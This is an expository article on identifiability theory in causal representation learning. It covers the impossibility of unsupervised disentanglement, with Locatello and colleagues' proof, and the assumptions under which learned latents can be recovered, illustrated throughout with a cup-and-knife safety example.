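# Identifiability in causal representation learning and the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

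## What it means to identify a latent variable

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw recordings such as images or sensor readings, the quantities that produced them and the causal relations among those quantities. Identifiability theory, its theoretical side, studies when this recovery is possible, since two models can fit the same recordings equally well and still give different accounts of what produced them. The field grew out of two older statistical methods, factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, and independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals. It matters for AI because neural networks form internal variables without being told which ones are right.

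Suppose a camera hangs above a table with a cup and a knife on it. A neural network turns each frame into a short vector of numbers, and a robot uses these vectors to predict the effects of its movements. For safety, the robot must keep the knife at least 20 centimetres from the cup. To check this distance from a vector, we need to know which of its numbers, if any, represent the positions of the cup and knife.

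Proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees face this problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes pairing an AI system with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification is written in the world model's terms, so a proof about "distance" applies to the real gap between cup and knife only as far as the model's variable tracks that gap. People must therefore be able to trust the world model, and ideally to understand and audit it. An auditor would like to know whether training determined what the network's numbers mean.

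### The definition

The two positions help generate the frame, but the camera records only pixels, so the positions are latent variables. An unknown map g, called the mixing function, turns the latents z into the frame x = g(z). It covers everything between the table and the pixels, such as the lighting, the lens and the surfaces. The network's encoder f computes a representation ẑ = f(x), whose coordinates are the learned latents.

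Most of the theory needs g to be smooth and invertible. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) and *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) both assume this. In the table example, invertibility means that no two arrangements produce the same picture, so the assumption fails if the knife slides out of sight under the rim of the cup. The 2023 paper also assumes that the number of latents is known, which is much harder to determine in a real kitchen than on a table with two objects.

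Identifiability is a general statistical notion. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a family of distributions P_θ with parameter θ identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. A biased coin with probability θ of heads is identifiable, because enough tosses let us estimate θ as precisely as we like. Their counterexample is a simulated coin that draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and shows heads when the number is positive. Only the ratio μ/σ affects the tosses, so the pairs (1, 2) and (10, 20) give identical coins. This is a property of the model, so neither more data nor a better algorithm can distinguish the two pairs.

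Two models from the assumed class, with mixing functions g and g̃ and their own distributions over latents, may produce exactly the same distribution of frames. They then assign each frame x the latents z = g⁻¹(x) and ẑ = g̃⁻¹(x), which are related by ẑ = h(z), where h = g̃⁻¹∘g. The latents are identifiable up to a set H of transformations, the remaining ambiguity, if h belongs to H for every such pair of models. If the learner trains an encoder f on some objective instead of fitting a distribution, the same definition applies with h = f∘g, which must belong to H for every f that minimises the objective.

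H, the set of transformations up to which the latent variables are identified, can never shrink to "no transformation at all", since nothing in the pixels determines whether the cup is coordinate 1 or coordinate 2. A guarantee with a very large H is of little use, and *ICE-BeeM* (2020) notes that the equivalence class has to be narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions. The size of H also depends on the evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking or weighing.

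### Kinds of remaining ambiguity

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the cup and the knife slide along one edge of the table, at c and k centimetres from its middle, so that z = (c, k). Six kinds of ambiguity recur in the theorems.

| Remaining ambiguity | Formula | What the learned numbers might be |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | ẑ = PSz, where P reorders and S has only +1 or −1 on its diagonal | (−k, c) |
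| Component-wise | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(zⱼ), one j for each i, every hᵢ invertible | (k + k³, c) |
| Block | ẑ_A = h(z_A) for a group A of latents, h invertible | (c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂), if the cup can move in two directions c₁ and c₂ |
| Orthogonal | ẑ = Qz, with QᵀQ = I | ((c + k)/√2, (c − k)/√2) |
| Linear | ẑ = Mz, M an invertible matrix | (2c + k, c + k) |
| Arbitrary invertible | ẑ = h(z), h any invertible map | (a, k + a³), with a = c + k³ |

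It is tempting to read the table as a ladder from best to worst, but the order is only partial. Yao and colleagues prove which guarantees imply which. Recovery up to reordering, rescaling and shift is stronger than component-wise recovery and also stronger than recovery up to a matrix, and both of those are stronger than recovery of a block. Between a component-wise guarantee and a linear one there is no ranking. (The vocabulary is a trap here: "affine identifiability" in that paper means reordering, rescaling and shift, with no mixing, while elsewhere the word "affine" often covers a full matrix.)

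The safety rule shows why the missing ranking matters. If the cup is at 10 and the knife is at 30, the true gap is 20. Under the signed permutation in the table, the network represents these positions as (−30, 10), and an engineer who subtracts one number from the other gets a gap of 40. This mistake is easy to correct, because one frame with known positions is enough to determine the order and the signs.

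In the component-wise example, moving only the knife still changes only one number, and a rule about one object, such as "the knife stays within 40 cm of the middle", becomes a pair of thresholds on that number. Measuring the gap between two objects is harder. Each coordinate is like a ruler with unevenly spaced marks, so subtracting a reading on one from a reading on the other gives nothing useful until someone calibrates both, which takes labelled frames all along the edge.

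The linear example looks worse, since neither coordinate belongs to cup or knife. Yet here the network holds (50, 40), and the gap is 3 × 40 − 2 × 50 = 20. The same weights work for every frame, and two labelled frames are enough to find them. So for a rule about distance along a line, the representation that looks more entangled is the easier one to use. An orthogonal ambiguity has all this and one property more: the difference between two frames, ‖z − z′‖, comes out the same in the learned coordinates, so the vector shows correctly how much the scene has changed. (That is a distance between scenes, and the safety rule needs a distance between objects.)

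Block identifiability guarantees that groups of variables are separated from each other, but the variables within a group may still be mixed. Two learned numbers together determine the cup's position and do not depend on the knife, but neither number need correspond to left-right or front-back position. If the variables are identified only up to an arbitrary invertible map, the learned vector still contains all the information about the scene, but the variables can be mixed in any way, and only a flexible model trained on many labelled frames could recover them.

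### How assumptions shrink the ambiguity

In the classical linear case, x = Az for some matrix A. For any invertible M, the latents Mz with the mixing matrix AM⁻¹ give exactly the same x, so the latents are initially ambiguous up to an invertible linear map. If we also require the latents to be uncorrelated with unit variance, z and Mz can both satisfy this only if MMᵀ = I, which means M is a rotation or a reflection. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) uses normalisations of this type, including a looser one that fixes the variances but lets the latents correlate. These normalisations set the units by convention, so if the cup's position varies twice as widely as the knife's, one unit of the cup's coordinate covers twice as many centimetres.

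Whether the rotation can be determined depends on the shape of the distribution. If c and k are independent Gaussians, a scatter plot of the two is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. This is the old "factor rotation" problem, and Hyvärinen and colleagues show it by noting that the density of the data depends only on ‖x‖, so the rotation drops out of the formula. If instead each object is equally likely to be anywhere along its stretch of the edge, the plot is a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose two coordinates are no longer independent. The only rotations and reflections that map the square onto itself are the eight signed permutations of the two coordinates.

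In linear independent component analysis, if the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, they can be recovered from a linear mixture up to order, sign and scale. However, a photograph is far from a linear mixture of positions, and when the mixing function g is nonlinear and unrestricted, independence and non-Gaussianity are no longer enough to identify the latents.

### Latents that cause one another

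Independence is also an odd thing to assume about a table. Whoever lays it probably puts down the cup first and then the knife, about 15 cm to the right. A structural causal model writes this as a set of assignments:

c := u_c

k := c + 15 + u_k

Here u_c and u_k are independent random terms that represent small variations in each placement. In general, every latent variable has an equation zᵢ := mᵢ(its causes, uᵢ), and the arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) stress that the mechanisms can be independent even when the variables are not. The positions of the cup and knife are strongly correlated, but a change in how people place the cup need not change how they place the knife beside it. The joint distribution factors as p(c) · p(k | c), with one factor for each of these habits. The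 factorization p(k) · p(c | k) is equally valid mathematically, but a change in how people place the cup generally changes both of its factors.

An intervention changes one of the equations. It is perfect if it cuts the variable off from its causes, as when a robot arm drops the knife at a random spot regardless of the cup, k := ũ. It is soft if it only alters the mechanism, as when a left-handed person lays the knife on the other side, k := c − 15 + u_k, and the knife's position still depends on the cup's. Schölkopf and colleagues use "perfect" only for setting a variable to a constant, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues also include setting it to a random new value, and their theorems use this broader sense. Interventions reveal the direction of causation, because moving the cup changes where the knife goes but moving the knife doesn't affect the cup. Passive frames alone fit "cup causes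 knife" and "knife causes cup" equally well unless one adds assumptions about the form of the equations.

Disentanglement, the older goal, means that changing one true factor changes only one learned coordinate. Such work usually assumes that the factors are independent, meaning their graph has no arrows, and *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) treats disentanglement as a special case of its own problem. Causal representation learning lets the latents depend on one another and tries to learn the graph as well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues aim to recover both the encoder and the graph, up to component-wise rescaling and a relabelling of the latents that is consistent with the arrows.

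The extra freedom allows another false solution. The random terms u_c and u_k determine every frame as completely as c and k do, and they are independent, so a method that looks for independent coordinates will favour them. Its second coordinate would then be k − c − 15, the knife's deviation from its usual place beside the cup, which changes when somebody moves only the cup. This coordinate is convenient for the 20-centimetre rule, but it is not enough by itself for a rule about knives hanging over the edge of the table.

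Finding the variables and finding the graph also take different assumptions. Yao and colleagues argue that a known invariance, a feature that stays fixed across datasets or views, can be enough to recover the variables even if the invariance has no causal meaning, but that recovering the graph generally requires interventions or restrictions on the form of the equations.

### Scoring a recovery

Researchers who simulate the scene know z, so they can score what an encoder found. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between learned coordinates and true latents, under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest. R² is the share of a true latent's variance that a regression on the learned coordinates predicts. For uncorrelated latents, the 45-degree mixture in the table has an R² of 1 under linear regression but an MCC of only 0.71. Harmless warping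 also lowers MCC. If the knife is equally likely to be anywhere within 50 cm of the middle, k + k³ correlates with k at about 0.92, although component-wise recovery is perfect.

In experiments, too, a learned representation can contain most of the information about the latents without separating them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, trained a causal method on simulated robot videos with 57 latents and got an R² of 0.82 but an MCC of only 0.25. On images of a ball on a slope, with seven latents, a related method reached an R² of 0.91 and an MCC of 0.48. Even 0.48 is weaker than it looks, because an even rotation of seven uncorrelated latents would already score 1/√7, or 0.38. With the causal constraint unchanged, replacing the reconstruction objective with a contrastive one, which trains the encoder to pick out matching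 pairs, raised the MCC to 0.36 on the videos and 0.62 on the images.

The useful check for a block is to measure R² on the latents outside it as well as those inside it. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain of three variables and trained an encoder whose two-coordinate block should have contained the first and third. Regression from that block predicted those two with R² of 0.86 and 0.87, and the middle one with 0.07. The low score is as necessary as the high ones, because a block that also predicted the middle variable would have failed to separate it from the other two.

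## The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement

For a linear mixture x = Az, principal component analysis turns x into uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance. Recovering z then requires only a rotation or reflection, and linear independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the one that makes the coordinates independent.

Hyvärinen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why correlations cannot determine that rotation. A set of n variables has about n²/2 covariances, but A has n² unknown entries. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its covariances, so if the latents are Gaussian, no amount of data can determine the rotation.

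Non-Gaussian latents are easier to recover because of the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the latents lie in the directions where the data look least Gaussian. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, κ = E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. If y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1, then κ(y) = w₁⁴κ(z₁) + w₂⁴κ(z₂). For two uniform latents, κ is −1.2 along either latent's axis and −0.6 at 45 degrees, where both weights are about 0.71. An algorithm that rotates the direction to maximize |κ| therefore stops at one of the latents. For two Gaussian latents, κ is 0 in every direction, so maximizing |κ| cannot identify them.

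Kurtosis is only a convenient measure of non-Gaussianity, though. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the example of a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and +a or −a with probability 1/6 each. Its excess kurtosis is exactly 0, even though it is far from Gaussian. The kurtosis search fails on such latents, but they are still identifiable because the theorem only requires them to be non-Gaussian.

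That theorem is due to Pierre Comon (1994), and *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates it. The latents must be independent, none of them constant and at most one of them Gaussian, and the mixing matrix must be orthogonal, which principal component analysis can always arrange. Then a further orthogonal transformation of x has independent coordinates if and only if it returns the original latents, up to order and scale. One Gaussian latent does no harm, since there is no second one to rotate it with. If there are several, the damage stays local. Forré proves that when two models fit the same data and a column of one mixing matrix has no counterpart (up to scale) in the other, the latent attached to that column must be Gaussian. The key mathematics dates from the 1950s, when Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved it as a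 fact about the Gaussian distribution. (In some theorems about world models trained by prediction, Gaussian latents play the opposite role and make recovery possible.)

### Endless solutions when the mixture is curved

If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map, independence does not single out the true latents. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without some limit on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and showed how to build them.

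An appendix to *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives a recipe for turning observed variables into independent ones. For two observed numbers x₁ and x₂, y₁ is the share of all observations whose first number is at most x₁. Among observations with this same x₁, y₂ is the share whose second number is at most x₂. Whatever the value of x₁, y₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is independent of y₁. Each additional variable is handled the same way, with all the earlier ones held fixed.

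The recipe, often called the Darmois construction, works on any continuous data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that it gives independent coordinates even when the true latents depend on one another. So independent coordinates are not evidence that a network found the true latents, or that the true latents are independent.

A small case shows what the recipe returns. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. When the sum is at most 1, the recipe gives

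y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂),

with a similar pair of formulas when the sum is larger. These two numbers are independent and uniform, exactly like the latents, but y₁ measures the total and y₂ measures the first latent's share of it. Linear ICA would have no trouble with the same data, because the mixture is linear and the latents are not Gaussian. The ambiguity appears only when the algorithm may also use curved maps.

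One solution easily yields others, because any area-preserving map of the unit square onto itself turns one pair of independent uniform variables into another. For example, one such map rotates each thin ring of a disc inside the square about the disc's centre by its own angle, with the angle shrinking to zero at the rim. Every choice of angles gives a different solution. Non-Gaussianity can no longer identify the true latents, because a nonlinear rescaling can give a coordinate any continuous distribution.

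Hyvärinen and Pajunen also showed that, in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles locally (a conformal map) and some further assumptions hold. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* gives a later proof that conformal maps are identifiable. Whether a camera's map from positions to pixels is close to conformal is a separate question. On his list of publications, Hyvärinen describes the 1999 result as applying to data with no temporal structure, and most of the later positive results drop that condition.

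### The theorem and its proof

In the late 2010s many researchers hoped to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images with variational autoencoders. These pair an encoder with a decoder, a network that turns latents back into an image, and train both on the assumption that the latents follow a simple fixed distribution. Most variants added a penalty that pushed the learned coordinates towards independence. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled data alone is not enough to learn disentangled representations.

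Their Theorem 1 concerns a latent vector z with d > 1 coordinates and any distribution P whose density factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). It asserts that there are infinitely many invertible maps h, from the support of z (the region where z can lie) onto itself, with two properties:

- ∂hᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u;
- P(z ≤ u) = P(h(z) ≤ u) for every u in the support.

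The first property means that every coordinate of ẑ = h(z) depends on every true latent, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The second means that ẑ has the same distribution as z.

The proof builds h in four steps.

1. Replace each latent by its rank, vᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of zᵢ, the probability of a value no larger than the given one. Each vᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1. The vᵢ are still independent, because each depends only on its own latent.
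2. Turn each uniform number into a Gaussian one, wᵢ = Φ⁻¹(vᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The vector w is now a round Gaussian cloud.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix Q with no zero entry, w′ = Qw. The covariance of w′ is QQᵀ = I, so w′ is the same round cloud.
4. Undo the first two steps coordinate by coordinate, ẑᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(w′ᵢ)). Since w′ has the distribution of w, ẑ has the distribution of z.

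It remains to check that everything is mixed. By the chain rule,

∂ẑᵢ/∂zⱼ = Qᵢⱼ · [pⱼ(zⱼ)/φ(wⱼ)] · [φ(w′ᵢ)/pᵢ(ẑᵢ)],

where φ is the standard normal density. Both brackets are positive almost everywhere, so the derivative can be zero only if Qᵢⱼ is zero, and Q has no zero entries. There are infinitely many such matrices. Locatello and colleagues pick a number α between 0 and 0.5, form the unit vector v with v₁ = √α and every other entry equal to √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), and set Q = I − 2vvᵀ, a reflection. Each α gives a different Q and so a different h.

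Rotating a uniform distribution on a square by 45 degrees changes the distribution, and linear ICA relies on that change. But the theorem allows nonlinear maps, which can transform the square into a round Gaussian, rotate it without changing its distribution, and then transform it back into the original square.

Let g be the true mixing function, so that x = g(z). A rival model has latents ẑ = h(z) and mixing function g̃ = g∘h⁻¹. Then g̃(ẑ) = g(z), so the two models produce the same picture from corresponding latents, and since z and ẑ have the same distribution, they produce each picture equally often. The same holds if the picture also contains random noise. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to ẑ, and nothing in the pictures shows which of the two models is the true one.

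### Two uniform latents and a 45-degree rotation

A cup slides along the front edge of a one-metre table and a knife along the back edge, independently and with every position equally likely. Each position is recorded as a fraction of the edge from left to right, so 0.5 is the middle and 0.841 is about 34 cm to the right of it. The latents are already uniform, so step 1 changes nothing. Step 3 uses a 45-degree rotation, which sends (w₁, w₂) to ((w₁ − w₂)/√2, (w₁ + w₂)/√2). The table below shows the steps for two frames that differ only in the cup's position.

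| | Cup in the middle | Cup moved right |
|---|---|---|
| True latents (cup, knife) | (0.5, 0.841) | (0.841, 0.841) |
| As Gaussian values | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After the rotation | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.41) |
| Rival latents | (0.24, 0.76) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Only the cup moved, but both rival latents changed. The rival latents are still independent and uniform over many frames, like the true ones.

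Changing one rival latent also changes both real factors. If we start again from the first frame and raise only the first rival latent, from 0.24 to 0.50, the cup moves on the table from 0.5 to 0.69 and the knife from 0.841 to 0.69. Someone who took the rival latents as the real factors would call this one change, and a movement of the cup alone a mixture of two. We prefer the cup and the knife because we know about objects, and the unlabelled frames don't contain that knowledge.

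Suppose a safety rule requires the first latent, the cup's position, to stay below 0.6, which is 10 cm to the right of the middle. An engineer applies the rule to the first coordinate of a trained network's output. If the network has learned the rival latents, this coordinate is below 0.6 exactly when Φ⁻¹(cup) − Φ⁻¹(knife) < 0.36, so the cup can be almost anywhere as long as the knife is far enough to the right. In the second frame of the table, the cup is at 0.841, well past the limit, but the frame passes the check because the network's first coordinate is 0.50.

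This would happen often. With a rotation of 45 degrees, about 30% of the real violations would pass the check and about 20% of the permitted arrangements would set it off. The total number of alarms would still look right, because the cup is beyond 0.6 in 40% of arrangements and the first rival latent is above 0.6 in exactly 40% too. With a rotation of 10 degrees, the check would miss about 7% of violations. With 90 degrees, where the first coordinate is the mirror image of the knife's position, it would miss 60%. Unlabelled frames fit all these angles equally well, so they do not determine which error rate applies. One labelled frame, such as the second one in the table, is enough to expose the problem at 45 degrees.

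### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only independent latents. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent latents, but the longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), still gives it only as an expectation, in a footnote. The extension is easy to sketch for a causal model in which independent noise terms determine the latents, as in the example where people lay the knife beside the cup. Applying h to the noise terms and then running the causal equations as before gives new cup and knife positions with the same joint distribution as the old ones. A proof would still have to show that every coordinate mixes with every other.

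A more important limit is that the rival model must be among the models under consideration. Its mixing function is g∘h⁻¹, and the theorem allows any generative model, so nothing excludes it. Linear ICA considers only linear mixing functions, which excludes the rival when the latents are uniform, because g∘h⁻¹ is then curved even though g is linear. If the latents are Gaussian, h is simply the rotation Q, so g∘h⁻¹ is also linear and the rival stays in the class. The theorem is therefore consistent with Comon's. Vaguer restrictions, such as a general preference for smooth decoders, may not help much. At the centre of the table, with both objects at 0.5, the derivative of h is exactly the 45-degree rotation, so g and g∘h⁻¹ would be about equally smooth there.

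The theorem also concerns which solutions exist given unlimited data, not which one training reaches. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that the problem remains with infinite data, whereas a simple classifier trained on labels would eventually become as accurate as possible. They call z and the alternative to it "equally plausible". They also claim that no model can find a disentangled representation from unlabelled samples alone, which goes further than the proof. A model could find one by luck or because of its architecture, and they later acknowledge that training may naturally settle on the true latents. The proof shows that, for arbitrary data, there is no guarantee that a model has found a disentangled representation.

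The theorem leaves room for inductive biases, and Locatello and colleagues argue that they are needed in both the model and the data. The model needs a bias so that training picks out particular solutions, and the data must have a structure that makes those solutions the true ones. For example, a learner restricted to linear mixtures finds the latents up to order, sign and scale when the pictures are linear mixtures of uniform latents, but it can give a wrong answer when the mixtures are curved. In the commentary, they advise stating openly which biases or labels a method depends on, partly because of the same paper's experiments with more than 12,000 trained models. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) found that imprecise labels on 0.01 to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and pick out disentangled models for the seven data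 sets he studied.

Mathematically, most of this result was known by 1999 from work on independent component analysis, since for uniform latents the map h is one more of the volume-preserving maps in the older argument. Locatello and colleagues largely acknowledge this. The introduction to their 2019 paper presents the result with the words "perhaps unsurprisingly" and cites Hyvärinen and Pajunen for similar results. They claim as new the explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other, including for latents with, say, a uniform distribution, which a plain rotation would change. The older result left open the possibility that the extra solutions mix the latents only slightly or only in places. Theorem 1 rules this out by giving solutions that mix all of them almost everywhere.

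The theorem also applied directly to the methods in use in 2019. The six that Locatello and colleagues tested were all designed to make the learned coordinates independent across the data set, and z and h(z) meet that requirement equally well. Anything that favors z over h(z) has to come from something else in the training, such as the network's architecture or the way its encoder adds noise.

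## Unsupervised learning in practice, and the assumptions that rescue it

The impossibility theorem does not determine which solution training reaches, so a method could still find the true latents in practice. In the same 2019 paper, Locatello and colleagues tested this on six popular variants of the variational autoencoder.

### Six methods and 12,600 models

The encoder of a variational autoencoder turns each image x into a small Gaussian cloud q(z | x), with a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate. The decoder rebuilds the image from a random point z in this cloud, and training maximises

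E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and p(z) is a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Locatello and colleagues explain in the longer journal version that the KL term, averaged over all images, equals I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where I(x; z) is the information that the latents carry about the image and q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole data set. Pulling q(z) towards p(z) therefore pushes the learned coordinates towards independence.

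The six methods strengthen this pull in different ways. β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β above 1, which also reduces the information z carries about the image. AnnealedVAE lets the KL term grow gradually during training, so the encoder can learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise only the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)), which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise the mismatch between q(z) and a distribution with independent coordinates.

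Locatello and colleagues trained each of six methods at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. The data sets contained simple images, such as coloured shapes, cars and toys, with known true factors, so the researchers could score every model on six measures of disentanglement. All models had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates.

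As the penalties got stronger, the random points drawn from the clouds became less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of each cloud as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. A lucky seed with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky seed with a good one, and no method consistently scored best.

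This would matter less if one could train 50 models and keep the best, but computing any of the six scores requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tested measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no clear relation to disentanglement. They also chose settings on one data set and used them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the disentanglement score changed too. Chance would give about 50%. Even when only the random seed changed, the figure was 80.7%.

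Many researchers had also hoped that disentangled representations would let later models learn from fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. They advise caution about this result because the models were not reliably disentangled. They also didn't test other possible benefits, such as interpretability, which the engineer with the cup and the knife needs.

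### Restricting the mixing function

However, a camera is a specific kind of function, and a learner with good reason to rule out the rival mixing function g∘h⁻¹ can also rule out the rival latents.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume that g is a local isometry, which means that a small step in the latents moves the picture by a distance equal to the length of the step, from any starting point and in any direction. The condition is JᵀJ = I, where J is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latents. If two models satisfy this condition and fit the same frames, the map between their latents preserves small distances, and on a connected region only rotations, reflections and shifts do that. ICA can then remove the rotation if the latents are independent and non-Gaussian.

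The condition only needs to hold after some rescaling of each latent separately, and the guarantee is then component-wise.

In the table example, the cup is on the front edge and the knife is on the back edge. When the cup moves a little, a thin strip of pixels changes on each side of it, and the strips are about the same size wherever the cup stands. The knife changes other pixels. After one rescaling for each object's size, the map from positions to pixels is therefore close to a local isometry. The map from the rival latents to pixels isn't, because the same change in the picture can correspond to different distances in the rival coordinates. Moving the cup from 0.5 to 0.841 changes the picture equally wherever the knife is, but the move covers a distance of 0.37 in the rival coordinates when the knife is at 0.5 and 0.17 when it is at 0.977.

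Horan and colleagues' algorithm fits a flat patch to each picture and its nearest neighbours, aligns the patches, and then applies ICA. They tested it on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images from the image generator StyleGAN2, varying two factors in each set. It succeeded on all eight. On cats that differed in pose and fur colour, it reached an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary autoencoder. These tests are easier than real scenes such as a kitchen, though, because they had only two factors, and both were directions in the generator's own latent space.

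They also propose a score that needs no labels, the correlation between distance in pixels and distance in the representation for pairs of similar pictures. On the cats it was 0.68 for the algorithm and 0.12 for the autoencoder. A low score shows that the learned coordinates are not isometric, but a high score does not show that the true factors are. Horan and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of Nash and Kuiper, isometric coordinates can approximate any smooth surface of pictures arbitrarily closely. These coordinates may still not correspond to the cup and the knife. Suppose two hidden levers each move both objects in the way the rival latents do. The levers are then the true factors, but the frames and the score are the same as before.

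### Perpendicular effects and sparse effects

Local isometry also fixes how strongly each latent acts on the picture, which is a strong assumption. A cup looks larger as it comes closer to the camera, so each centimetre of movement changes more pixels. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele and colleagues keep only the condition on directions. The size of each latent's effect may vary, but its direction must be perpendicular to those of the other latents' effects, so JᵀJ must be diagonal. The idea is that separate mechanisms should not be tuned to one another. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, credit this work with excluding the known false solutions for certain nonlinear mixtures of independent latents. Gresele and colleagues did not prove that the ambiguity is component-wise for every mixing function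 with perpendicular effects.

Simon and colleagues claim to have closed this gap. Their first theorem gives component-wise recovery if the latents are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Their second allows dependent latents if every combination of values can occur. That condition fails when the cup and the knife are on the same edge, because they cannot be in the same place. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which does not restrict the mixing function, although they present it as a challenge to the impossibility claims.

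Independence and perpendicular effects alone do not identify the latents. Let two independent uniform latents produce x₁ = Φ⁻¹(z₁) and x₂ = Φ⁻¹(z₂), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Their effects are perpendicular, and the data form a round Gaussian cloud. The 45-degree rotation from the impossibility proof then gives two other independent uniform latents whose effects on x are also perpendicular. Simon and colleagues rule out this case by requiring the mixing function to stay smooth up to the edge of the latents' range, where Φ⁻¹ goes to infinity. They also require any interaction between latents to be visible already when the latents vary one at a time. This condition is hard to check for a given camera because it compares pairs of candidate models.

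In experiments with 720 synthetic models, unconstrained networks fitted the data but did not recover the latents. Networks trained with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects often came close to perfect recovery. The true mixing functions had perpendicular effects by design.

Their explanation of why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed may be more useful. The encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, and this noise damages the reconstruction least when the coordinates affect the image in perpendicular directions. To test this, Simon and colleagues gave β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution without changing the pressure towards independence. A disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, both among the 2019 data sets. So some of the disentanglement came from the shape of the noise. The result still depended on the random seed,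 as the score of 0.53 varied by ±0.30 across ten seeds.

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, limit which observations each latent can affect. For every latent, there must be a group of observed variables that have only this latent in common. For example, one sensor might depend on latents 1 and 2, another on 2 and 3, and a third on 1 and 3. The first and third sensors share only latent 1, so latent 1 meets the condition, and so do the other two. If the latents are independent and the learner chooses a fitting model with as few dependencies as possible, the remaining ambiguity is component-wise.

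When the cup and the knife are on separate edges, each pixel depends on at most one object, whereas with the rival latents many pixels depend on both coordinates. If the objects share an edge, nearly every pixel along it depends on both, and the condition fails. A learner could notice a failure, because even the sparsest model that fits the data would have dense connections. But a sparse model does not prove that the true factors act sparsely, as the example of the hidden levers shows.

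### Agreement between trained models

Even when nobody knows the true latents, we can train a network twice and compare the results. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same representation, up to a simple class of transformations. It is structurally identifiable if the representation also matches the true latents. Both definitions allow a small error ε. If two engineers train networks on data from the table and both networks learn the same rival latents, the networks agree perfectly, but both let the cup go past its limit.

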